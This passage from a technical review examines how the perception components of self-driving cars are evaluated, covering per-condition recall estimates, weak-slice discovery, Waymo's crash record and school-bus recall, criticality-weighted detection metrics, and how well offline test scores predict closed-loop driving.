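The two 95% ranges differ proportionally less in width than in u, because the width grows with the square root of u. The pooled estimate is about 0.653 ± 0.006 and the marginal one about 0.653 ± 0.028. Neither range shows that there is a situation with a recall of 0.25, so engineers need the separate rows of the table to see the weakness in fog.

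Part of the ratio also comes from the number of situations the data is divided into. Each situation has its own W of 2, so the weighted average of the uncertainties over k well-filled situations is about 2k/n, or k times the pooled value of 2/n. Five kinds of weather at three times of day would give a factor of about 15 even if the detector worked equally well in all of them.

The pooled recall equals the average of the situations' recalls, weighted by their observed frequencies. If the images are a random sample of future driving, Herd and colleagues' criticism that the pooled estimate is potentially overconfident is therefore too strong. Their criticism is justified when the mix of conditions may change. If one in ten people that a car meets were in fog at dawn or dusk, and the rest in clear daylight, the expected recall would fall to 0.9 × 0.650 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.61.

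### Sensitivity to priors and wrong labels

The base rate hardly matters when there is plenty of data. When Herd and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected recall rose from 0.6499 to 0.6503 on clear days, but from 0.217 to 0.283 in fog at dawn or dusk. The paper describes the larger shift as roughly 3%, but its results show a difference of 6.7 percentage points.

When a situation has very little data, the base rate can largely determine the expected recall. The data contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The measured recall is 0, but the expected recall is 0.33, with an uncertainty of 0.67. Anyone who read only the expected values would conclude that the detector is better at detecting trucks on foggy nights than people in fog at dawn, although it missed the only such truck in the data. A per-situation report therefore has to include the counts or the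 uncertainty.

Wrong labels distort the estimates more. Herd and colleagues simulated them by moving up to half of the evidence for clear days into two harder situations, snowy nights and fog. The estimate for snowy nights, for which they had substantial data, changed moderately, while a small amount of misplaced evidence visibly raised the estimate for fog. The figures below come from applying their formulas to their published counts.

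| Share of clear-day evidence wrongly filed under fog at dawn or dusk | Observations in fog | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 64 | 0.51 | 0.030 |
| 3% | 149 | 0.59 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 446 | 0.63 | 0.004 |

If 1% of clear-day observations are mislabelled as fog, the apparent recall in fog doubles, because there are nearly 200 times as many clear-day observations as fog observations. If 3% are mislabelled, fog at dawn or dusk appears slightly safer than a rainy night.

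These numbers fit poorly with two conclusions in the paper. Herd and colleagues write that the risk ordering of the situations stayed the same for realistic labelling errors, which would be true here only if a 3% error rate were unrealistic. They also write that uncertainty increases as more evidence is misplaced, but under their formula it has to decrease in the situation that receives the evidence. Labelling errors can therefore produce the false precision that the method is meant to prevent. Checking the labels by hand is quick where it matters most, since a situation with 22 people in it takes a few minutes to review.

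### Updating the guarantees from field data

CUBICS is also intended for use after release. A developer can run a component in shadow mode, in which it processes real sensor data without influencing the vehicle, and add each success or failure to the contract. The car's situation is not always certain, so Herd and colleagues divide each result among the possible situations by probability. If the car assigns a probability of 0.8 to one situation and 0.2 to another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's.

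This fractional updating uses every observation, but it mixes evidence from different situations. Suppose a car assigns a 50% probability to fog whenever the view is hazy, and there really is fog half of those times. Half of the evidence credited to fog then comes from haze without fog. If true recall is 0.25 in fog and 0.65 in haze without fog, the estimate for fog settles at 0.45, and more data only reduces the uncertainty around that wrong value. Neither experiment tests for this effect, because the true situation was always known in the simulation and annotators supplied it in the BDD100K experiment.

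Old evidence causes a similar problem. Herd and colleagues give all observations equal weight regardless of age, and acknowledge that this can lead to overconfident guarantees if the component changes. Suppose a component succeeds 1,000 times in one situation, and then a software update makes it fail half the time. After 20 more trials with 10 failures, the expected success rate is still 0.989. Developers could start a new count for each release, but then they would have little evidence about the newest one.

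Shadow mode also requires a way to recognise failures. A detector records its false alarms but not the pedestrians it misses, so another sensor or a person has to notice those pedestrians, and fog may make that harder too.

### Performance against a graded condition

A category such as "foggy" groups thin mist with dense fog. When a condition varies continuously, developers can instead increase it step by step and plot performance at each level.

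Paterson and colleagues describe such a plot for the stop-sign detector, which must achieve a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Their aim is to show that the detector is no worse at spotting signs in fog than a highly competent human driver. They propose DeepCert, a tool that adds a modelled disturbance to images and measures its strength by a number ε. The mAP falls as ε increases, dropping below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. If normal operation never produces fog that dense, the developers can argue that the detector is robust enough to fog. The curve is an illustration, so 0.5 is not the measured limit of a real detector.

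A threshold like this is more useful than a row in a table for setting operating limits. The makers can forbid driving in fog beyond the threshold, as long as the car can measure fog density. They must also translate ε into a physical quantity, such as visibility in metres, and show that the modelled fog affects the detector as real fog does. Real fog hides distant signs more than near ones, so a model that dims the whole image evenly would make distant signs too easy to detect compared with near ones.

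The curve still averages over all signs at each level, so it can hide signs that the detector always misses. For classifiers, DeepCert can prove for each image in the verification set that no disturbance below a certain ε changes the answer. Developers could use those individual limits to find which signs fail early. Paterson and colleagues refer to a separate proof method for the boxes that an object detector draws, but it covers only small variations in the input.

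A fog curve also holds only for the other conditions in the test images, such as lighting. If the developers used images taken around noon, the detector might fall below the requirement at a much lower ε when the sun is low.

### Too many combinations

The six features in the stop-sign example have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Some are impossible, but Paterson and colleagues require data for each viable one. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of signs in a situation, developers must test it on about 60 independent signs there without a miss. All 1,728 combinations would require about 104,000 signs. Ordinary driving would supply far more signs than needed on clear days and almost no severely damaged ones in heavy rain. In the worked example, even images with heavy rain were too scarce, so the developers added synthetic ones.

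Herd and colleagues expect the same explosion in any realistic ODD, with estimates for many situations depending mainly on the starting assumption. They suggest hierarchical or factored models, in which related situations share information. For example, evidence from foggy mornings could partly inform the estimate for foggy evenings. This requires assuming that the two are similar, which can't be confirmed if one of them has almost no data.

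Another option is to report performance for each pair of conditions instead of every full combination. The stop-sign example has 183 pairs, such as heavy fog with a half-hidden sign, and each image counts towards 15 of them. Reporting only pairs would miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, so Paterson and colleagues add images of combinations that experts know to be difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

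Dividing operating conditions more finely does not help if the feature that causes the failures is missing from the list. Herd and colleagues mention people in dark clothing at night. If developers record only weather and time of day, these people are grouped with people in reflective jackets, and the assumption that the failure rate is constant within that situation is false. The marginal guarantee also cannot account for situations that nobody has encountered or thought of.

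### Searching for weak subgroups

Developers can use an algorithm to search the test results for groups of samples with unusually many errors, instead of choosing situations in advance. Researchers call these groups slices.

Early methods use a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then look for clusters of images with many errors. *GH-ESD* (2025) names Domino and FACTS as examples. A cluster may reflect a real weakness in the model, but developers have to work out what its images have in common before they can restrict the ODD or collect more data.

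*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) avoids this difficulty by starting from the ODD. It defines dimensions such as age, clothing colour and obstruction, and uses software to label every image along them because human labelling would be too slow and expensive. A second algorithm then searches the labels for the combinations where the model performs worst. Each weak slice has a description that a safety engineer can use, such as partly hidden people in dark clothes. However, the search cannot find weaknesses outside the chosen dimensions, and automatic labels bring back the problem of misplaced evidence.

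A single label for an entire image is often too coarse for an object detector, since the image may contain one pedestrian in full view and another behind a parked van. HiBug2, which *GH-ESD* also describes, uses a vision-language model to tag each object and looks for combinations of tags associated with errors. *GH-ESD* forms hypotheses about objects and their surroundings and tests them statistically. Existing benchmarks mostly cover whole-image classification, so *GH-ESD* introduces a new one, GESD, with labelled weak slices of individual objects.

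*CB-SLICE* (2026) finds weak slices using a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts people can name and then bases its decision on them. The slices are therefore described by concepts the model has learned rather than by explanations added afterwards. Developers often choose the number of slices to look for by rule of thumb. The paper reports that, on a task built from handwritten digits, the convergence of the method's training loss offered a principled guide to that number. However, developers have to train the extra model and need a suitable set of concepts. The paper leaves settings where concepts are incomplete, noisy or missing to future work, and in road traffic, lists of concepts are normally incomplete.

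Any such search will also find slices that look weak only by chance. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 0.65 everywhere, and an algorithm examines 100 separate groups of 22 people. The chance that the detector finds 9 people or fewer in at least one group, an apparent recall of 0.41 or less, is 84%. Developers should treat a discovered slice as a hypothesis and test it on new data. If the result holds on the new data, they can add the feature to the list of conditions and report it from then on.

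### Waymo's crash record and the school buses

Waymo publishes an unusually detailed record of its driverless taxis, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries on ordinary streets than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024, using about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and finds that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers. The table compares the two analyses by city.

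| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo: difference | IIHS: difference in police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not included |

Both analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often overall, but they differ on where the improvement is greatest. San Francisco has the largest improvement in Waymo's analysis and one of the smallest in IIHS's. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo also weights its benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. IIHS notes that its sample for Austin was relatively small.

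Waymo also breaks the record down by crash type. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The published comparison does not separate day from night, or one software release from another. It excludes motorways, where the cars had driven too few miles, and its cities have hardly any snow. Waymo explains that smaller categories would reduce statistical power, and that public data on human driving often lack the necessary detail.

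Waymo's school bus incidents do not appear in these figures. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, a software release from August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. While a car was waiting for a bus, the system could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions.

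The Austin school district counted more cases. On 24 November 2025, an official at the regulator cited 19 documented incidents in an email to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Education Week (2026) later reported 23, some of them after the recall.

Austin has the lowest rate of injury crashes in Waymo's table. This is consistent with the school bus incidents, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds miles to the crash statistics but no crash. Even spread over all 21 million miles that the cars had driven in Austin by June 2026, the 23 incidents amount to more than one per million miles, about twice the rate of injury crashes. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that Waymo again pointed to its record with pedestrians when it announced the recall. That record is good evidence about collisions with pedestrians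 in general, but very little of it involves children getting off school buses.

A breakdown by weather and light would not have revealed the problem either. The January 2026 incident that NTSB is investigating happened on a dry road in clear daylight, so CUBICS with the dimensions used for BDD100K would have classed it as the easiest situation. Those dimensions lack the relevant condition, a stopped bus with its stop arms out. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October 2025, within weeks of the release that caused it, when they analysed a rise in the rate of events in that one situation.

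It is less clear whether the repair worked. Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, in Transport Topics, quotes the school district's complaint that five violations had occurred after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about software updates. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update. But according to Coglianese, the regulator's inquiry of November 2026 will also examine what caused the incidents after the repair. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of these came before the August release, that release cannot have been the only cause.

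Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it. Human drivers also pass school buses, and in the January incident five other vehicles drove past the same bus. To show how its cars compare with human drivers and whether the repair worked, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped school buses its cars met under each software release and how often they moved off too early.

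## Weighting errors by the harm they could cause

A breakdown by situation still counts all missed objects within a situation equally. Several research groups have therefore developed measures that weight each error by its danger, using the object's type, position and speed. Most of these measures estimate an object's criticality, which is how necessary detecting it is for avoiding a dangerous situation. Some also estimate severity, or how badly a collision would hurt people.

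### Two detectors with equal recall

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) through a scene with ten objects. Detectors A and B each find nine of them, so both have a recall of 0.9. A misses a parked car 120 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the moving car's path, while B misses a pedestrian in the path, 24 metres ahead.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed it as a way to detect near misses objectively. For two road users on the same line,

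TTC = distance / closing speed.

If the object is stationary, the closing speed is simply the car's own speed.

| Missed object | Distance | TTC | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car (detector A) | 120 m | 8.0 s | 1.0 m/s² |
| Pedestrian (detector B) | 24 m | 1.6 s | 5.8 m/s² |

The last column assumes that the car takes 0.3 seconds to react. Detector A has several more seconds to find the parked car, while B's miss already requires near-emergency braking. The TTC of 8.0 seconds overstates the danger of A's miss, because the car would pass the parked car without touching it, and a strict calculation would give an infinite TTC.

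To classify a miss as critical or not, researchers compare the time to collision (TTC) with a threshold. Published thresholds range from 1 to 4 seconds, and B's miss is critical under a 2-second threshold but not under a 1-second one.

### What time to collision leaves out

If the pedestrian keeps walking across the road at 1.5 m/s, they will have moved 2.4 metres by the time the car arrives and may be just outside its path. A strict TTC would then be infinite for the pedestrian too, even though the car would narrowly miss a person it had not detected.

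TTC is also infinite when a car follows another at the same speed, however small the gap. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving from 2017, handles this case with a minimum distance. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates during its response time ρ and then brakes gently:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

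Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's acceleration, and b₁ and b₂ are the two braking rates. With both cars at 30 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 79 metres. A gap of 10 metres is therefore critical under RSS even though TTC is infinite.

Changes of course also cause problems for time-to-collision (TTC). *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting traffic conflicts, notes that turning, yielding and braking often violate TTC's assumptions at urban junctions. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) describes a real near miss between a truck and a bicycle. The truck's TTC, measured along its direction of travel, stayed above the braking thresholds throughout, apparently because the bicycle cut in from the side.

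Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, tested how well such measures detect danger. Using 159 simulated crashes from the DeepAccident dataset, they checked in each of 4,995 frames whether a measure marked the other vehicle in the crash as critical.

| Measure | Crashes with at least one marked frame | Share of frames marked | Mean time from first mark to crash |
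|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, threshold 1 s | 98% | 17% | 1.1 s |
| TTC, threshold 4 s | 98% | 35% | 2.6 s |
| RSS, sideways margin 1 m | 90% | 19% | 1.7 s |
| Time to accident | 100% | 98% | 5.7 s |

A low share of marked frames is partly correct, because the crash was still several seconds away in the early frames. But if the vehicles had kept their speed and course, the 4-second threshold would have marked the other vehicle nearly 4 seconds before the crash, rather than 2.6 seconds before it.

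The published formula for time to accident includes the vehicles' speeds but not the distance between them, and the measure marks almost everything as critical. It looks far better than the other measures because a test on colliding vehicles alone can't count false alarms. The same group later dropped it from its labelling method because of these false alarms.

Gamerdinger and colleagues recommend either combining several measures or also applying each measure from the other vehicle's point of view. The second option raised the share of frames that RSS marked from 19% to 38%.

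### The comprehensive safety metric

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, combine detection quality and danger into one score, S, between 0 and 1. They presented the metric at a conference in 2020, although the copy now online dates from December 2025. The calculation has four steps:

1. Quality. The detection score is the average of two older measures, MODA and MODP. MODA is 1 − (misses + false alarms) / real objects. MODP is the mean intersection over union (IoU) of the detected objects, which the metric reduces for imprecise boxes, most of all close to the car. A system that also tracks objects gets a similar tracking score.
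2. Relevance. The metric predicts everyone's position over 1.1 times the car's braking time. A missed object is safety-critical if it comes closer than its RSS distance in that period.
3. Severity. From the estimated impact speed and the type of road user, each critical miss gets a factor of 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries or 0 for a probable death. The lowest factor in a frame multiplies the scores for that frame.
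4. Time. Another factor falls from 1 to 0 as the delay in detecting critical objects grows from 0.1 seconds to the car's braking time.

S is a weighted average of the resulting detection and tracking scores.

Volk and colleagues demonstrate the metric on a street scene from KITTI with nine objects besides the car. The detector finds five and has no false positives, so precision is 5/5 = 100% and recall is 5/9 = 56%. Two of the four missed objects are safety-critical, one of them a cyclist. At the predicted impact speed the cyclist would probably die, so the severity factor is 0 and S = 0.

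Recall would also be 5/9 if the detector had found the cyclist and missed a harmless car instead, so S adds information that recall lacks. However, Volk and colleagues had raised the speeds in the scene so that a collision would occur. S would also be 0 if the detector had missed every object, so a score of 0 doesn't show how much else it missed.

They then compared three detectors, without tracking, on KITTI and on simulated roads.

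| Detector | KITTI: mAP | KITTI: S | Simulated motorway: recall | Simulated motorway: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN has a clearly higher mean average precision (mAP) than YOLOv3 but a slightly lower safety score. On the motorway, RRC has the highest safety score even though it finds only 4% of the objects. Volk and colleagues attribute this to RRC finding the most relevant objects.

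RRC scored 0.79 on a simulated country road, which the metric's scale rates as "very good", although its recall there was only 0.14. The printed formulas can't produce such a score. MODA can't be higher than recall, so even with perfect boxes the detection score would be at most (0.14 + 1) / 2 = 0.57, and the other factors can only lower it. The scene contains just two objects, and the paper's comments suggest that the calculation left out the more distant one. The formulas include no step for leaving out objects, so another team could not reproduce the score from the paper alone.

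### Measuring errors by braking and steering effort

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculate how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of each error, and express this in physical units instead of a score. They separate missed objects from false detections.

For a missed object, the maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the hardest braking needed at any moment while the detector misses it. If the object moves at constant speed, the braking needed in one frame is

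a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv × t)),

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The same formula produced the braking column for the parked car and the pedestrian. The full version also allows for the object's own acceleration and has a cap of 10 m/s². Kaul and colleagues call an MDR below 2 m/s² safe and one of 4 m/s² or more critical, so A's miss is safe and B's is critical.

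The false speed reduction (FSR) of a false detection is the average braking needed multiplied by how long the error lasts. In one recording, a tracker reported a non-existent car about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking needed never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the FSR reached 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

Lateral evasion acceleration (LEA) is the sideways acceleration a car needs to steer around an object. It equals 2Δy / T², where Δy is the sideways distance needed to clear the object and T is the time left to do so. In another recording, a system failed to detect a car ahead in the same lane. MDR reached its cap of 10 m/s², but LEA was only about 0.5 m/s², so a gentle lane change would have been enough to avoid the car.

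Kaul and colleagues tested three systems on two public collections of driving recordings, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. The table gives the results for cars in nuScenes. Each uninterrupted series of errors on one object counts once.

| System | Missed cars | Of these, critical | False cars | Total FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s |
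| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint reported more false cars than AB3DMOT, but its false cars would have caused a third less unnecessary braking because they were less persistent or less urgent. On Argoverse 2 the order of the two reversed. BEVFusion had by far the fewest false cars but the most critical misses. All three systems ran at the same confidence threshold, which affects each differently, and Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison depends on that threshold.

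FSR does not predict how much speed a car would actually lose. The largest value was 200 m/s (720 km/h), because the car in the recording never reacts to the false detection and the calculation adds the same braking demand frame after frame.

The paper's main finding is that 65% to 93% of errors fall below the thresholds for critical errors, though the counts in its results imply a range from 68% to over 99%. Either way, most errors would take little effort to handle, and a plain error count overstates the danger.

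The number of errors that remain depends heavily on how the vehicles are assumed to move. Before calculating any effort, Kaul and colleagues discard objects that could not collide with the car within five seconds. Their standard check allows for both vehicles speeding up, braking or swerving moderately, and it keeps 98% of the misses. A stricter check, based on a single predicted course for each vehicle, keeps 2%. Switching to the stricter check reduces the number of critical misses in nuScenes, including trucks, from 2,946 to 47.

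Neither number is a good estimate of the true figure. About 90% of the missed cars that the standard check classed as critical were outside the detecting car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side, and some were on the opposite side of the road. The stricter check may overlook collisions that would happen if a car changed course. Kaul and colleagues propose using maps to exclude irrelevant lanes, and recommend their measures for finding failures worth examining, "not safety certification".

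*Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* models how road users react to each other, which is more realistic than assuming fixed motion. However, its zones must be computed in advance, which takes more than 200 seconds.

### Combining object and lane detection in EPSM

*EPSM*, published in December 2025, comes from the Tübingen group that developed the comprehensive safety metric. It drops that metric's separate factors for tracking and detection time, which largely repeated other parts of the score. It also adds lane detection, because a car that misjudges its lane may steer towards an object it has also missed.

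The metric turns TTC into a criticality C between 0 and 1:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

The TTC formula gives a criticality of 0.94 for a TTC of 1.6 seconds and almost 0 for 8 seconds. To cover near passes, EPSM also calculates criticality from the time and distance of the closest encounter. It adds a rating for vehicles behind the car and uses the highest of the results. A pedestrian at normal walking speed gets a criticality of 1 within a circle of 5 to 6 metres. A car at 15 m/s travels that distance in 0.4 seconds, so the circle alone would not cover B's pedestrian in time. The calculation below assumes that the TTC formula applies outside the circle.

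Severity comes from models fitted to real accidents. For a pedestrian of age A hit at V km/h, the probability of death or serious injury is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = −2.9893 + 0.0013V² + 0.0286A.

The probability P that a pedestrian hit at 54 km/h dies or is seriously injured is 84% for a 30-year-old and 95% for a 75-year-old. EPSM converts these into severities I of 0.67 and 0.76, so it gives more weight to a failure to detect the older person. If P is below 50%, the paper treats the collision as harmless to the pedestrian, although a 30-year-old hit at 40 km/h has a 49% chance of death or serious injury.

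Each missed object has a weight w = C × I. The object score is

S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …),

where the c values are the criticalities of the same objects. The large multipliers are meant for the two most dangerous misses. (The paper sorts the weights in increasing order, which would give them to the least dangerous, so it presumably means the reverse.)

If the pedestrian has a criticality of 30 and the other objects in the scene have negligible criticality, detector A scores almost 1 and detector B scores 0.33. Criticality cancels out of B's score, leaving 1 − I. The same formula could score a scene whose only object is a missed car a minute away as badly as one with a missed car a second away.

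EPSM then combines the object score with a lane score, giving more weight to the worse of the two. If B's system detects the lane perfectly, the combined score is 0.42, which raises the rating from "very bad" to "bad, low probability of minor injuries". Under the injury model, the undetected pedestrian still has an 84% chance of death or serious injury.

The developers tested EPSM on the same 159 simulated crashes, using artificial sensor errors instead of a real detector. Mean precision was 0.996 and mean recall 0.95, but the mean object score was 0.70 and the lowest 0.02. In the collision-course example where F1 stayed high, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the undetected vehicle approached. The score therefore responds to dangerous misses as intended. The developers did not test whether systems with lower scores crash more often.

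### Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users

Criticality measures designed for vehicles don't allow for the way pedestrians can stop or turn at any moment. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) calculates the area a pedestrian could reach at a brisk 2.8 m/s. The area is roughly a circle, shifted forwards because turning round takes time. If it overlaps the area the vehicle could reach, the pedestrian is classed as critical.

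The same applies to anyone on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance. At 15 m/s and a braking rate of 6 m/s², twice the braking distance is 37.5 metres, so this includes B's pedestrian whichever way they walk.

To test the measure, the team needed labels for which road users really were critical. No standard definition exists, so it generated labels by rule for 5.5 million objects in DeepAccident. The results for pedestrians were:

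| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| RSS | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| New measure | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The new measure's printed precision and recall actually give an F1 of 0.61. The measure is the best of those tested but still misses more than half of the pedestrians labelled as critical. The comparison also favours it, because one of the labelling rules uses the same kind of reachable area.

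Gamerdinger and colleagues also trained models to predict the labels for all road users. The best, a random forest, reached an F1 of 0.936 in the results (0.96 in the abstract), compared with 0.355 for RSS. They chose its decision threshold on the test data, which makes the score higher than it would be on new data. A high score also shows only that the model reproduces the rules, including any mistakes in them.

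### Judgements in the weights and evidence for them

Every weighting involves decisions about harm. Volk and colleagues chose the factors 0.75 and 0.5 by spacing the levels between 0 and 1 rather than using injury data. They defend this by saying that users can adapt the metric's parameters to the system they are evaluating, but a developer could also adjust them until a favoured detector scores highest.

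The danger is real, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, show with their own measure. They give each object three weights between 0 and 1, for its distance, the distance at which it will pass the car, and the time until then. Each falls to 0 at a limit the user sets, following 1 − (x / limit)². The combined weight is

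κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_passing)(1 − κ_time).

They compared nine detectors on nuScenes under 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 to 1,425 of these combinations, depending on how precisely a detector had to locate a car. Some rankings changed because of tiny differences in score, such as 0.7903 against 0.7895.

The passing distance accounts for near misses, but it can also dominate the result. With the paper's example limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, the pedestrian that B missed has a weight of 1. The parked car that A missed has a weight of 0.98, because the vehicle will pass within 3 metres of it. Reducing the passing limit from 20 metres to 5 lowers that weight to 0.64. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say that the limits should follow from the application's requirements. For a safety case, developers would have to fix and justify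 the limits before seeing any results.

A single safety score also brings back the problem of aggregation. Volk and colleagues want one number so that people can compare systems quickly, and refer readers to ordinary performance measures for details. Kaul and colleagues report braking and steering separately because a combined value could hide which of the two would avoid the collision. Their approach suits a safety case better, since an engineer can compare a braking demand in m/s² with what the car's brakes can do, but cannot compare a score of 0.42 with any physical limit of the car.

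Evidence that the weights reflect real danger is still limited. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) objects that measures such as TTC infer risk from assumptions about motion and are not directly calibrated against observed collisions. In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) acknowledge "little evidence so far" that considering an object's relevance makes driving safer, and their own small test with a route planner gave mixed results. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, by the developers of the USC metric, goes further and compares the metric's scores with collision rates in simulated driving.

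## Whether component scores predict system behaviour

A better detector score matters for safety only if cars with better-scoring detectors also have fewer accidents. Testing on recorded data, known as offline or open-loop testing, can't show this directly, because a driver has already chosen the car's path and the model's output can't change the next frame. In online, or closed-loop, testing, the model's output moves a real or simulated car, and the car's new position determines the model's next input.

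Small errors can accumulate in a closed loop. Suppose two models each steer a car at 15 m/s, and each turns it wrongly by 0.5 degrees per second. One model's errors switch between left and right every tenth of a second, and after four seconds its car is less than 3 centimetres off course. The other model always errs to the left, and its car is a metre off course, enough to put its wheels over the lane marking. On recorded data the two models have the same mean absolute error, and the drift does not appear because every picture shows the road from the correct position. In a closed loop, the drifting car's camera also views the road from an angle that the model's training data may not contain, so the model's errors may grow.

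The rest of the system can compensate for a component's errors. A tracker can retain a pedestrian through three missed frames. At ten frames a second, someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves only 45 centimetres in that time. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, so the lidar (a laser scanner) can supply an object that the camera missed. A planner can also correct a bad decision a moment later, which is why Kaul and colleagues say that open-loop tests cannot reveal which errors would lead to a dangerous response. But the same parts can also make errors worse. A tracker that retains a false object can turn a brief mistake into seconds of braking, and a fusion rule that requires two sensors to detect an object can delay the response to a real hazard.

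### Steering error and driving quality

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer a car in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. An automated expert supplied up to 80 hours of training data and controlled the throttle and brake during the tests. They measured each model's steering error on recorded drives, then tested it on 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data.

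The correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, ignoring the sign, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about 15% of the variation. Recordings with deliberate steering disturbances raised the correlation to 0.54, and images from two extra cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side raised it to 0.77. These recordings contain views that a car would have after leaving the expert's path.

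Scoring only whether the model steered left, right or straight on also helped, giving a correlation of 0.65 on the ordinary recordings. Weighting errors by speed did not improve on the plain absolute error.

Two of the models had similar prediction errors, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The model that crashed typically turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, but a short mistake in a turn hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

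The correlation of 0.39 may be somewhat too low. Codevilla and colleagues calculated it after discarding the half of the models with the worst offline scores, and narrowing the range of scores usually weakens a correlation. A success rate from 25 trips also has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. Neither effect explains how a model with an ordinary offline score can crash every time.

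*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used simulator data to examine whether offline and online testing find the same faults. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), a later case study of networks that steer cars, found that offline testing missed many of the safety violations that online testing revealed. Large offline errors, however, always led to severe violations online. Offline testing therefore gives stronger grounds for rejecting such a model than for accepting it.

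The prediction is even less reliable when the driving is harder. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 models in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Its main measure of driving quality multiplies the share of each route completed by a penalty for infractions such as collisions. The left, right or straight measure correlated with this driving score at only 0.22, compared with the 0.65 it had reached in 2018. Another measure from 2018 counts steering errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle, and its correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Part of the drop may come from the change of outcome, since completing a trip is a cruder goal than completing it without infractions.

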